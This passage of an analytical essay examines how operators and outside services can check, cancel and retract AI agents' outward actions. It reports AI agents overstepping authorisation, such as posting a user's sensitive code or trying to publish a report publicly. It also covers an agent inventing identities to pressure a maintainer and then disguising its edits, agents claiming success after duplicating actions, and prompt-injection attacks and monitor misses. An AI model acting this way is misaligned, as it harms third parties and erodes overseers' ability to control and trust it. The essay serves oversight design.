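Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent's emails to customers have a 1 per cent chance of a serious error, and that each wrong email costs €5 in wasted time and lost goodwill even after a correction. A member of staff who costs €30 an hour can check one email in a minute, for €0.50, or a mass mailing and its recipient list in ten minutes, for €5. Checking a single email costs more than the expected loss of €0.05, but checking a mass mailing costs less than the expected loss if an error would reach more than 100 customers.

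| Action | Expected loss without a check | Cost of checking | Hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One email | 1% × €5 = €0.05 | €0.50 | No |
| The same text to 4,000 customers | 1% × €20,000 = €200 | €5 | Yes |
| 4,000 individually written emails | 4,000 × €0.05 = €200 | 4,000 × €0.50 = €2,000 | No |

The mass mailing is worth holding because a single check can prevent a mistake that would reach every recipient. The individually written emails have the same expected loss, but a person would have to read all of them to find the 40 or so that are wrong. Checking a single email is worthwhile if the error rate is above 10 per cent. The AI Village agents' error rate was far higher, with errors in most of their emails.

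The rule assumes that a check catches every error. If a reviewer catches only a share *d*, the benefit falls to *d* × *p* × *L*. A reviewer who catches one error in seven saves about €29 on the mass mailing, at a cost of €5. For a single email with a 50 per cent chance of error, the same reviewer saves €0.36 and costs €0.50. Careless review can therefore cost more than it saves, even when the agent is very unreliable.

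*L* should include losses to outsiders, but an operator may be tempted to leave them out. If the false record costs Lind a contract worth €10,000, a 1 per cent chance of error means an expected loss of €100, far more than the price of a brief check. The shop itself may lose nothing, so an operator who counts only its own losses will release such records unchecked.

*L* also depends on what the outside party allows. The case for holding an action is strongest when mistakes are hard to repair. If the supplier lets customers cancel an order free of charge for a day, a mistaken order costs little and the shop has less reason to hold it.

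### How often agents overstep

Applying the rule requires a value for *p*, and the research offers only rough guidance. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 44 documented cases of agents going beyond their instructions and turned them into 286 test tasks. In one task, the user asks for help with a programming error and allows the agent to consult a forum. In a test run, the agent found the fix but also, without the user's authorisation, posted a reply containing sensitive code from the user's account. The researchers ran each task with four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three agent programs, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2 per cent of runs, with rates ranging from 10.5 to 26.6 per cent across configurations.

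More reasoning made almost no difference overall to how often agents overstepped. In matched pairs of tasks, they overstepped in 23.5 per cent of runs under ordinary pressures and in 17.6 per cent when the task contained malicious instructions, so a filter that detects only attacks would miss much of the overstepping.

Zhang and colleagues built every task around a situation in which an agent was known to have overstepped, or a variation on one. Their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to exceed the authorisation therefore goes too far, because the figure doesn't describe an average working day. Many of the actions, such as deleting files in the user's own workspace, were also not outward.

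Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0 per cent of runs, against 21.6 per cent for the rest. The association held after adjustment for the model, the agent program, the reasoning effort and the subject area. It may partly reflect differences between runs in which agents asked and runs in which they didn't. Unlike real users, the simulated user was also always available and refused every unauthorised action an agent proposed.

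### What different gates would catch

Waghmare and Sufi compared several approval rules by replaying 2,158 recorded runs of one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from two public test collections. They counted the points at which each rule would have required approval. The testers had planted malicious instructions in 949 of the runs. The attack succeeded in 47 of these, and Waghmare and Sufi could identify the action that carried it out in 29 of those 47.

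A comparison covered three rules for when an agent must ask before acting. Under the first, it asks only about high-severity actions, and under the second, it asks before any action that changes data. The third also depends on the session's history. Once the agent has read data, it must ask before any action that could send data out, unless the operator has listed the destination as safe.

| Rule | Attack actions held, out of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
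|---|---|---|
| High severity only | 9 | 1,087 |
| Any change to data | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session-aware | 29 | 1,904 |

The session-aware rule held 11 more attack actions than the read/write rule, with only nine more requests. But all 11 depend on counting a web page visit as a possible way of sending data out. This is a reasonable precaution, since a web address can contain stolen data. When Waghmare and Sufi treated web pages as ordinary reading, the session-aware rule held 18 attack actions, the same number as the read/write rule.

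In the replay, the session-aware rule would also have sent more than a fifth of the agent's actions in the harmless runs to a reviewer. Only 119 of the 770 harmless runs that had originally succeeded would have finished without a request for review. Because no one was there to answer the requests, the study measures how many attack actions would have reached a reviewer, but not how many the reviewer would have refused.

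In ordinary use, however, few actions appear to be irreversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 actions by agents that its business customers and other developers had built on Claude. Claude rated only 0.8 per cent of the actions as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. It judged that 73 per cent involved a person in some way, although manual checks showed that it tended to overestimate human involvement. Nearly half the actions were in software development, where agents make many small edits and run many tests. The share of irreversible actions could be far higher for an agent that handles correspondence or purchasing.

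### Prompts that nobody reads

Opponents of routine approval base their case on that 0.8 per cent. They argue that if most actions are harmless, requiring approval for every action mostly produces interruptions, and people learn to click through them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Many of these approvals are presumably correct, because most commands are safe.

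To test whether people were paying attention, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a programming task and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and fell to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was introducing an automated alternative, but a refusal rate this low is hard to dismiss despite both limitations.

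Other research supports this. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people who review code written by agents approved more of it over time and wrote 28 per cent fewer comments. Some of this could be justified trust, but the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments, which suggests that they were looking less closely. Thirteen of the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) said they used "Always Allow" simply to get rid of prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that the user had turned on automatic approval in 80 of 290 reports of agents damaging files.

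Holding actions also makes the agent less useful to its operator. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested a gate that refuses any action for which it cannot find a good enough way to undo the effects. The tests used six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Average task scores improved in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. Weaker models often did better on the airline tasks, presumably because the gate stopped some of their mistakes, but the strongest model's score fell from 0.66 to 0.54 on those tasks and from 0.38 to 0.17 on the shop tasks.

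Some operators deploy agents specifically to take outward actions. In his reply to Willison, Adam Binksmith defended AI Village's email accounts by explaining that the project wanted to see how well agents could run a merchandise shop or organise an event. Requiring agents to wait for a person before every message would make this a poor test.

Anthropic concluded from its study of agent use that a legal requirement to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It found that experienced users of Claude Code use automatic approval more but also interrupt the agent more often. It would focus instead on whether people are in a position to monitor an agent and intervene when it matters. That approach works well for code that a programmer can test before release, but less well for an email, because the recipient may already have it by the time the operator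 notices and interrupts.

### Holding fewer actions

The obvious way to reduce prompt fatigue is to ask for approval less often. If only one action in 125 is irreversible, as Anthropic's figures suggest, an operator could let the agent read, calculate and draft freely, and hold only the actions that would reach outside people or systems. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer named Kai who works this way. He lets an automated check approve all his coding work but switches back to manual approval for work that touches other teams. When Claude Code reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he reads each review before it goes out.

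People also seem to pay more attention when they have something worthwhile to judge. Anthropic found that users rejected 39 per cent of Claude Code's plans and 3 per cent of its requests to run a command. Users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the gap does not measure how well they spot danger, but it does show they don't approve everything automatically. An outward message may also be easier to judge than a command, since a shopkeeper who cannot read code can still see that a desk should not cost €49.

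*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether the user could recover from the action, and should add a stronger warning or a second confirmation if not. Operators can also give standing permission within limits, such as a rule in *Options, Not Clicks* that lets an agent email only addresses at one company. But *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes that a permission set in advance may not fit a later situation. For example, a rule that only limits recipients would not stop the agent from emailing a wrong price to an approved address.

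An automated reviewer can take over much of the checking. Claude Code's auto mode holds risky actions while a second model examines them. It blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. Anthropic's findings therefore count against asking a person about everything, but they support a check before release. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The check blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do.

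The automated check also has weaknesses. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version blocked only 0.4 per cent of harmless actions but missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Anthropic does not recommend replacing careful human review with the check when the stakes are high. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) adds that commercial products often leave users to choose between frequent permission prompts and an automated reviewer they have little control over.

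Given these replies, waiting is still a drawback, but only for outward actions. Kang and colleagues tested outright refusal, whereas a held action can still go ahead once someone approves it. A mailing to 4,000 customers usually loses little by waiting ten minutes. An agent that trades shares or answers customers in a live chat may lose most of its value if it has to wait, so its operator has to rely more on limits set beforehand, such as a maximum payment or a fixed list of things the agent may offer.

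### Errors that look correct

Even an attentive reviewer can only compare an action with what they know. In the furniture shop, the owner would probably have noticed the €49 price immediately, and one approval would have covered all 400 emails because they had the same text. The order for 200 desks looks wrong only to someone who remembers that the shop wanted 20. Checking the order against the import declaration wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the declaration also lists 200. A reviewer who didn't remember the right number would have to go back to the spreadsheet that the agent misread.

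The error in the record about Lind is even harder to catch. The shop regularly sends such records to the rating service, so the agent is authorised to send one. The record contains no secret, and a supplier's failure to deliver is not unusual. A check like Cordon's would let it through unless the operator had added a rule that compares each name with the shop's own orders. A busy owner might approve it quickly. Lind would recognise the error immediately, but would not see the record before it goes out because the hold is inside the shop.

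## The case for cancellation and compensation by outside services

Some mistakes will get past any check the operator makes before release. Even a better agent could not repair them alone, because repair depends on whoever received the action. Supporters of cancellation and compensation therefore want banks, sellers, booking sites and public offices to offer standard ways to cancel or offset what an agent has done.

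Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare the problem to road safety, which depends on traffic lights and emergency lanes as well as driver training. Much research on agents resembles driver training, and they argue that somebody also has to build the shared systems around the agents. One of these systems is "rollback infrastructure", which consists of the mechanisms that void or undo an agent's actions and the interfaces through which people can use or request them. Chan and colleagues use "rollback" loosely, and much of what they describe is compensation.

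Banks can already void fraudulent payments, and social media companies can take down posts. Chan and colleagues want such services to be easier to reach, to handle far more requests, and to exist in fields that have none. They also suggest using them for more than reversing the operator's own losses. The administrators of a messaging channel could withdraw a message that is spreading malicious instructions from agent to agent. Two people could let their agents trade on the condition that the deal is void if an independent monitor finds that one agent manipulated the other.

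Zhai and colleagues formalize the argument by considering a user who changes their mind while an agent is working. If the agent has only read information, it has nothing to undo. It can usually reverse a reversible action at little cost, but offsetting a compensable action, such as booking a ticket, always costs something. If an irreversible action conflicts with the new request, the agent cannot fully satisfy that request.

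The proof adds little to the definitions, because Zhai and colleagues define a compensable action as one that has no exact inverse. It also does not establish how large the costs are, but it is useful in practice because it shows who can lower them. An operator can postpone irreversible steps on its own, but only the company that runs a service can add a cancellation call to it or redesign its actions to be reversible.

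Zhai and colleagues also propose a reversibility ratio, *ρ*, the share of an agent's available tools that only read information or have exactly reversible effects. An agent with ten tools, two of which send emails or make payments, has a ratio of 0.8. They conclude that a run of *n* actions should contain at least (1 − *ρ*) × *n* actions whose effects cannot be exactly reversed, which for this agent is 20 in a run of 100. This estimate holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. An agent that handles correspondence might use its email tool for half its actions, while a research agent might hardly use it.

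### Sagas

Database engineers worked out how to organise cancellations across many steps long before agents existed. In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) addressed transactions that take hours or days and lock records that others need. They proposed splitting such a transaction into a series of short ones, which they called a saga. Each short transaction commits on its own and frees its records immediately.

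Other users can then see and build on unfinished work, and a failure halfway leaves the earlier steps committed. For each step *T*, the programmer therefore supplies a compensating step *C*. The system guarantees that either the whole series runs,

*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ,

or, if it stops after step *j*, that the completed steps and their compensations run in this order:

*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁.

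Undoing steps in reverse order matters when a later step relies on an earlier one. If an agent opens an account with a hotel chain and then books a room through it, it should cancel the room before closing the account. The repair procedure published by Zhai and colleagues goes through the steps in their original order, so it would close the account first.

A compensating step reverses the saga's own change rather than restoring the old data. Suppose a flight has 80 reserved seats and a saga reserves one more, making 81. Two other customers then book, making 83. If the saga fails and the system writes back the old figure of 80, it erases both customers' bookings. The compensating step should subtract one, leaving 82. Waghmare and Sufi's procedure for removing only the agent's edit from a shared file follows the same principle.

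Now suppose an agent arranges a consultant's visit to a client. It books a flight for €320 and a hotel for €450, emails the client to confirm a meeting on Tuesday morning, and then tries to buy the train ticket for the last part of the journey. The train is full and there is no other way to arrive in time. The agent compensates for the completed steps, starting with the most recent:

| Completed step | Compensating step | What remains |
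|---|---|---|
| 3. Email confirming the meeting | A second email withdrawing the confirmation | Both emails in the client's mailbox |
| 2. Hotel, €450 | The hotel cancels and refunds €450 | A cancelled booking in the hotel's records |
| 1. Flight, €320 | The airline cancels, keeps a €60 fee and refunds €260 | A loss of €60 |

All three compensating steps have worked, but the consultant has lost €60 and the client may already have moved another appointment for the meeting. The hotel and the airline could define what cancelling means and charge for it, but nobody can define a cancellation for an email that the client has read.

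The agent could have avoided the email problem by sending the confirmation last. In Garcia-Molina and Salem's design, the final step needs no compensating step if it also completes the saga, because nothing after it can fail. An operator can therefore put the hardest action to undo at the end, without anyone's permission.

A saga would not have helped the furniture shop, where every step succeeded. Its compensating steps run when a step fails or the program decides to abort, and neither happens if nobody has noticed the mistake. By 09:06 the shop's order was complete and the supplier had it. The shop could still send a cancellation, but it would work only if the supplier was still accepting them.

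### Undo stubs and deadlines

Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues (2025) suggest how services could state such terms in a form that programs can read. They describe NaSh, a design for a command line that takes instructions in ordinary language. NaSh keeps the old version of every local file a command changes, so the user can restore it much later. It blocks calls to outside services unless the user allows them, because it cannot undo them.

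Gyawali and colleagues propose *undo stubs* for a future in which programs like NaSh make many of these calls. A stub is a small piece of code through which one program calls another. A service's developers would write two stubs for every action it offers, one that performs the action and one that undoes it. They would also decide what undoing means. Some services might allow it only for a limited time, and others might not offer it at all. A cloud provider might shut down a rented server but keep the payment.

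The service would return an *undo context* with its response. This short record would list these limits, such as a deadline, and contain what the caller needs to start the undo. If the service itself relied on other services, it would combine their terms with its own in the record, for example by choosing the earliest deadline.

The earliest deadline governs because undoing the whole requires undoing every part. Suppose a travel site sells a package at noon. The airline accepts cancellations until noon the next day, the hotel until 18:00 and the car rental firm until 14:00. A customer who cancels at 15:00 gets rid of the flight and the room but still has to pay for a car. The site can therefore promise to cancel the whole package only until 14:00, and in practice until slightly earlier, since it needs time to pass the request on. If *d*₀ is the site's own deadline and *d*₁ to *d*ₙ are those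 of the services it uses, the deadline for the package is

*D* = min(*d*₀, *d*₁, …, *d*ₙ).

Adding a service to the chain can shorten the time to cancel but never lengthen it, and if any one service has no undo, the package as a whole can't be undone. The site should pass on the separate deadlines as well as the combined one, because at 15:00 a customer may still want to cancel the flight and the hotel.

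Gyawali and colleagues present undo stubs and contexts as speculation about future services. One problem to solve before anyone builds them is that the undo context arrives with the response, after the agent has acted. An operator deciding whether to hold an order for approval needs to know the terms for undoing it, so services would also have to publish those terms in advance.

The other problem is that a cancellation period can put the burden of waiting on the supplier. If an operator holds its own order for ten minutes before sending it, the supplier is unaware of the delay and loses nothing. But a supplier that allows ten minutes for cancellation already has the order and may have started work. It can protect itself by not starting until the deadline passes. A ten-minute wait hardly matters, but a supplier that gives customers a full day to cancel might start every order a day late, including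 those from customers who never make mistakes.

### Knight Capital and the trades that stood

A stock exchange can cancel a completed trade between two other parties. In August 2012, the New York Stock Exchange had to decide how far to use that power because of a conventional trading program at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares.

According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician installed new software on only seven of eight servers. The new software reused a switch that had once activated a disused program, which was still on the eighth server. The old program no longer tracked how many shares it had traded, so it kept sending orders after customers' orders had been filled. While processing 212 small customer orders, it sent millions of orders to the market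 in about 45 minutes, resulting in more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for over 397 million shares. Knight lost more than $460 million.

That afternoon the exchange cancelled trades in six of the 154 stocks in which Knight had traded, or about 4 per cent. Its notice, which NPR quoted, covered only trades made between 9:30 and 10:15 at prices at least 30 per cent above or below the day's opening price. Daily Maverick reported that trades in the other affected stocks stood.

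Few trades qualified for cancellation because exchanges judge an error by its price. Treasury & Risk (2012) reported, after a separate incident that December, that Nasdaq's rule on "clearly erroneous" transactions covers trades at prices "substantially inconsistent with the market price at the time of execution". The rule therefore does not cover a broker's accidental purchase of a million shares at roughly the market price. A price test also leaves considerable distortion in place. The SEC found 37 stocks whose price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

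Knight was left with about $3.5 billion in shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion in other shares it did not own. According to The New York Times' *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012), Knight's losses appear to have come from selling overvalued shares back into the market at lower prices.

A price test would also catch only some of the furniture shop's mistakes. A rule could automatically flag an offer of €49 for a €490 desk because the price is so far from the usual one. But the order for 200 desks was at the supplier's normal price, and only the shop knew that it wanted 20. A rule that covered this second kind of mistake would have to rely on the buyer's account of what it had intended, and a buyer who regrets a purchase can make the same claim.

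### Why counterparties resist cancellation

An investor who sold shares to Knight may have already spent the money. Suppose the shares opened at $10 and she sold 1,000 of them at $13, then used the $13,000 to buy shares in another company. If the exchange cancels the sale, she gets her original shares back and must return the $13,000. She still owns the other shares, which may have fallen in price since she bought them. The cancellation has moved part of Knight's loss to her, even though she made no mistake.

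The SEC found that Knight's orders had given some traders worse prices and others better ones. Cancelling every trade would have helped the first group at the expense of the second, and both groups would have had to sort out whatever they had done since.

A fixed threshold makes this risk easier to manage. A trader who sells far above the opening price knows that the exchange may cancel the sale, while one who sells close to it can safely spend the proceeds. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC at the time, defended the rules in the statement reproduced in CMS's *SEC* (2012), saying that clarity about which trades exchanges could break had given the market certainty. An exchange that cancels trades without such a rule may be in breach of contract, as a Singapore court found in *Quoine v B2C2*.

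Chan and colleagues expect ordinary merchants to raise a similar objection, because cancellations make demand hard to predict, especially if the rate varies. A supplier that loses 5 per cent of its orders every week can allow for that when it buys wood. If it loses none one week and 30 per cent the next because a popular agent has a new fault, it will have too much wood or too little. Examining the requests also takes human or AI labour. Chan and colleagues think governments could require cancellation where its benefits outweigh these costs, much as US law already lets consumers dispute fraudulent credit card charges.

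They also warn of moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. Suppose each mistaken order costs the supplier €40 to cancel, 5 per cent of an agent's orders are wrong, and the shop could catch every mistake with a €0.50 check on each order. The supplier's expected loss without checks is 5% × €40 = €2 per order, four times the cost of the check. But if cancellation is free, the shop saves nothing by checking, so it will release the orders unchecked. A €40 cancellation fee gives the shop a reason to check and pays the supplier for the wasted work.

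Chan and colleagues suggest making access to the mechanism depend on insurance premiums, deductibles or shared payments, which would have a similar effect. A fee also gives counterparties a reason to offer cancellation. The restaurant that charged an Instinct user $200 for an unauthorised booking, for example, was paid for the empty table.

However, cancellation fees have to stay close to the counterparty's real cost. If they are much higher, cancelling may cost the operator more than keeping what the agent bought, and the right to cancel is of little use. If they are much lower, an agent can book tables at five restaurants and cancel four an hour before dinner, which would suit its user but hurt the restaurants.

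### When the repair does harm

Knight's staff made the problem worse while trying to fix it. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, and according to the SEC this caused more customer orders to activate the old program on those servers too. Knight had no procedures for such an incident, and its staff were working on a system that was still connected to the market.

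AI agents often repair their own work without knowing exactly what has already happened. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) studied recordings of agents in AppWorld, a simulated set of shopping, mail, payment and other apps, where agents act by writing short programs. If a program puts a product in a cart, saves a delivery address and then crashes while placing the order, the cart and the address have already changed, but the agent receives only an error message. In 70.6 per cent of 1,897 crashes that followed at least one attempted change, the agent rewrote its program and made the same changes again.

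To find out how often this did harm, Trofimov and Novikov drew a random sample of 200 crashes, half from models released before 2025 and half from later ones. They replayed each run and compared the apps' databases before the crash, just after it and at the end. In 145 cases, they confirmed from the databases that the program had made some of its changes before crashing, and the outcome was clear in 143. In 30 of those 143, the agent then did something the task did not allow, and the damage remained at the end of the run. After weighting for the uneven mix of older and newer models, they estimate a rate of 24.6 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 15.6 to 34.4.

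Twenty of the 30 harmful recoveries repeated something the agent had already done. Four destroyed data unrelated to the task, mostly by emptying a shopping cart the user had filled before the run. The other six were new mistakes, such as ordering the wrong product. A simple monitor for repeated calls caught 75 per cent of the duplicates in the wider sample but only 41 per cent of all the harm.

The crashes may not have caused all of this. An agent can order the wrong product without a crash, and the study has no comparison group of runs without one. Nearly all the confirmed cases come from the shopping app, more than half involve one small model, gpt-oss-20b, and only nine of the 200 sampled cases involve models from 2026. The one-in-four figure is therefore a poor guide to how a current model would behave. The underlying problem is more general, because any agent that sees only an error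 message has to guess which of its actions took effect.

Compensation depends on the same knowledge. An agent that cancels an order it never placed may cancel somebody else's, and one that clears the cart to start again deletes the user's choices. Garcia-Molina and Salem had programmers write the compensating steps in advance to avoid improvised repairs. They also suggested storing that code in the database before the saga's main work begins, so that it would survive a crash. An operator can similarly write and store compensating steps for an agent's common actions, so that the model decides only whether to use them.

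Users of real systems have also reported repeated effects. The reports Zheng and colleagues collected include duplicate emails from CrewAI, a framework for running teams of agents, and duplicate charges after retries in n8n, a tool for automating office work. A duplicate charge can be refunded, but the customer may have gone overdrawn in the meantime, and there is no equivalent of a refund for a duplicate email.

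### Idempotency keys

The usual protection against duplicates is an *idempotency key*, a reference number that the sender attaches to a request and reuses on every retry. The service acts only once per key and answers any retry with the original result. A well-designed service also rejects a request that reuses a key with a different amount or recipient.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that checking before a retry cannot always replace a key. The argument concerns a request without a key that times out, so that the agent gets no answer:

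1. The service may never carry out the request, or it may still carry it out after a delay *δ*. The agent cannot tell which.
2. If the service never carries it out, only a second request can complete the task. An agent that always completes the task must therefore send one within some time *T*.
3. Suppose the service is merely slow, and *δ* is longer than *T* plus the time *λ* that new records take to become visible. Every check the agent makes before its retry then finds nothing, just as if the first request had failed. The agent sends the second request, and the service carries out both.

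Waiting longer before retrying prevents duplicates only if the service guarantees a maximum processing time, and few services document one. With an idempotency key, the agent can retry immediately, because the service will act on only one of the two requests.

Li tested this in 25,930 simulated runs with nine models, using services for billing, email, social media and other tasks. When the service had acted but its response was lost, the strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5 per cent of runs, because they checked the records before retrying. When the first request was still in progress, the same models duplicated the action in 56 per cent of runs. When the network delivered one request twice, which the agent can't see, the action was duplicated in 74 per cent. Li then let every action that changes something accept a key. Agents used keys in 98 per cent of runs, and the overall rate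 of duplicates fell from 28 to 4 per cent.

Better models almost eliminated the duplicates that an agent could prevent by checking carefully, but had much less effect on the others. This is good evidence that some repairs need a change in the service. Li introduced the faults deliberately, so the rates do not show how often duplicates happen in normal use. In 90 per cent of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so an operator who relies on the agent's report will usually not know that there is anything to cancel.

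A key works only if the sender reuses it, and studies differ on how far the model can be trusted to do so. In Trofimov and Novikov's pilot, gpt-oss-20b supplied identifiers for its own actions while recovering from 17 crashes. Enforcing the identifiers reduced harmful recoveries only from six to five, because the model gave the same action a new identifier. Zheng and colleagues saw the same problem when an agent restarted from a checkpoint and paid twice. Most of the difference may arise because Li's agents were usually retrying a call they could still see, while these agents were rewriting a program or had lost the record of the first attempt.

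An ordinary program should therefore create the keys and store them where rolling back the agent will not erase them. When Li added a program that attached keys automatically, and every service accepted them, 99 per cent of runs completed the task without a duplicate.

The program still needs to recognise when two requests are the same action. It could compare their contents, but people sometimes want to do the same thing twice. Trofimov and Novikov calculated that comparing contents would have caught every harmful change in 14 to 18 of their 30 harmful recoveries. In 30 cases, most of them harmless, it would also have matched changes that the task required, such as putting a product back in the cart after an order had failed. A safer method is to assign the key when the operator or the program first decides on the action, so that a deliberate second purchase gets its own key.

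Services can keep a similar record of approvals. In another test by Zheng and colleagues, an agent had used a manager's one-time approval to delete a customer's data. After a restore, the agent held the approval again and tried to use it to delete another customer's data. A service that checked only whether the approval was genuine accepted it both times the researchers tried this, but a service that kept a list of used approvals rejected it.

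### Where cancellation is missing

No one knows how many outside services offer agents a usable way to cancel. Few studies of agents address even the easier task of repairing an agent's own stored data. *Always-On Agents* covers 435 works, of which 27 offer any mechanism for rolling back decisions that bad data affected, and none reports how often recovery succeeds or what resources it requires. The survey describes these counts as rough estimates. If anything, its searches probably overstated the share, because many of them targeted rollback and related topics.

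Some of an agent's effects will also be much easier to cancel than others. The furniture shop could use an undo stub to cancel the order for 200 desks, and a key would prevent it from ordering another 200 when it restarts the agent. A customs authority could offer something similar for the import declaration. But the customers who read about a €49 desk have no system in which the shop could cancel anything.

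Lind's problem is different, because the rating service could easily build a way to withdraw a record. But under Gyawali and colleagues' design, the service would return the undo context to the shop, which made the call, and the shop does not yet know the record is wrong. Chan and colleagues' broader idea, an interface for requesting an undo, could also be open to Lind, but Lind would first have to learn that the record exists.

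## The case for a duty to retract and notify

The rating service has no reason to doubt the record about Lind, and a subscriber who looks up the firm sees an ordinary entry. Only the furniture shop can discover the mistake, because only it can compare its agent's log with its own orders. People who favour a duty to retract and notify start from this imbalance and argue that an operator who cannot undo what its agent did can still give outsiders time to protect themselves. A supplier who hears at 09:15 that an order is wrong can stop cutting wood, but one who hears a week later can only argue about who pays.

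An agent can also make itself hard to trace from outside. The AI Security Institute reports that in its cyber tests, one agent invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into approving its code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Anyone reading the discussion later would have found altered text from people who did not exist. The institute had its own transcripts of the runs to rely on when it and GitHub notified the affected users.

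### Recalling an email

Unlike undo-send, recall tries to remove a message that has already arrived. Microsoft's *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall* describes how this works in Exchange Online, the company's email service for organisations:

1. The sender selects the message and chooses to recall it, which generates a recall request.
2. Exchange intercepts the request and tries to delete the original permanently from each recipient's mailbox. It keeps trying for up to 24 hours.
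3. If the sender chose to replace the message, Outlook sends the new version as ordinary mail.
4. The sender gets a link to a report on what happened in each mailbox.

Exchange's recall feature can delete messages even after people have read them, unless an administrator has turned this off. In 2023, Microsoft put the average success rate of recalls at more than 90 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for the older version. But a recall does not delete copies that a recipient has forwarded by hand, and a mailbox under a legal hold keeps a copy that lawyers can find later.

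All of this works because one organisation controls both the sending and the receiving end. Microsoft originally ruled out recalling messages from other organisations, for privacy and legal reasons, but relaxed that rule in the summer of 2026. Microsoft's *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online* (2026) describes the new function, which is off by default. Administrators at the receiving organisation have to turn it on and list the outside organisations whose recalls they will accept. Recall attempts by anyone else fail. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Cross-Tenant Message Recall and Duplicate DDG Detection Enhance Exchange Online Messaging* (2026) points out that messages sent to Gmail or Proton addresses still cannot be recalled.

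The furniture shop might persuade its supplier to put it on such a list. The shop's 40 customers are mostly private individuals with personal email accounts, so a recall would probably reach few or none of them.

Deleting a message after someone has read it can also add to the confusion. A customer who remembers a €49 desk but can no longer find the email cannot check what it said and does not know why it disappeared. The operator should therefore replace the message or send a correction, even where recall works.

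### Deleting a post and its copies

An operator can delete its agent's post on X in a few seconds. According to X's *How to delete a Post*, this removes the post from the account, from followers' timelines and from X's own search results, along with any simple reposts. Posts in which other people pasted the text, or reposted it with a comment, stay up. X has no bulk deletion, so if an agent publishes 300 posts overnight, the operator has to remove them one by one.

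Search engines may keep showing the old text for a while. People who do not own a page can use Google's *Refresh Outdated Content tool* to report that the page is gone or has lost important content. Each address needs a separate request, which Google may take a few days to process. The tool does not work while the text is still on the live page, so someone whom an agent has attacked there can use it only after the operator has removed or changed the attack.

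Archives give the operator a similar advantage over the person the post is about. People can use the Internet Archive's *Wayback Machine Exclusion Request* form to ask for old copies of pages to be removed from its public collection, but they have to show that they control the website or the account that posted the material. Being named on a page is typically not enough. Under these rules, the operator of MJ Rathbun could have asked the Archive to exclude the post about Scott Shambaugh, but Shambaugh probably could not.

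Some material ends up in copies that neither the operator nor the platform can delete. Programmers who work on a shared project usually keep a full copy on their own machines. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* explains that nobody can delete material from those copies remotely, so the owner has to send the other programmers instructions and rely on them to clean up. In such cases, retracting the material mostly means notifying the people who hold copies.

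Shambaugh wanted the agent's traces kept as evidence, so a duty to retract should not require operators to destroy records. The operator can remove a false post from public view, keep a complete copy, and offer that copy to the person the post is about before asking any archive to remove its own.

### Withdrawing a filed form

The body that receives a form decides whether anyone can withdraw it. Companies House, which runs the UK's company register, removes information if it is satisfied that the information is false or misleading, that someone sent the document without the company's knowledge or authority, or that the recorded transaction never happened. It asks for evidence and may leave complex cases to a court (Companies House, 2024). An operator whose agent filed a false document should probably apply on the ground that the document is false, because an operator that gave the agent its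 filing credentials may struggle to argue that it never authorised the filing. For most corrections, the company has to file a replacement document (Companies House, *File a second filing of a document previously delivered (RP04)*, 2014).

The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, does not let people edit a comment on a proposed rule after submitting it online. They have to send another comment that refers to the first and corrects it. Agency staff cannot edit a comment posted on the same website either, according to the US Fish and Wildlife Service's *How We Handle Your Comments*. The original and the correction can therefore both stay on file, and the correction helps only those who find it.

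Small details of the original filing can make a correction harder. The comment website issues a tracking number only if the person submitting ticks a box to receive confirmation by email. If an agent leaves the box unticked, its operator may have to search the public file for the comment before referring to it in a correction.

Tax authorities have a routine for correcting mistakes. The IRS's *Topic no. 308, Amended returns* tells American taxpayers to file an amended return if their income, deductions or tax liability changes, though the agency may correct some other errors itself. The furniture shop's import declaration would need a similar procedure at the customs authority. The right figure depends on how many desks the supplier agrees to ship, so the shop may have to report the error first and supply the correct figure later.

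### Whom existing duties inform

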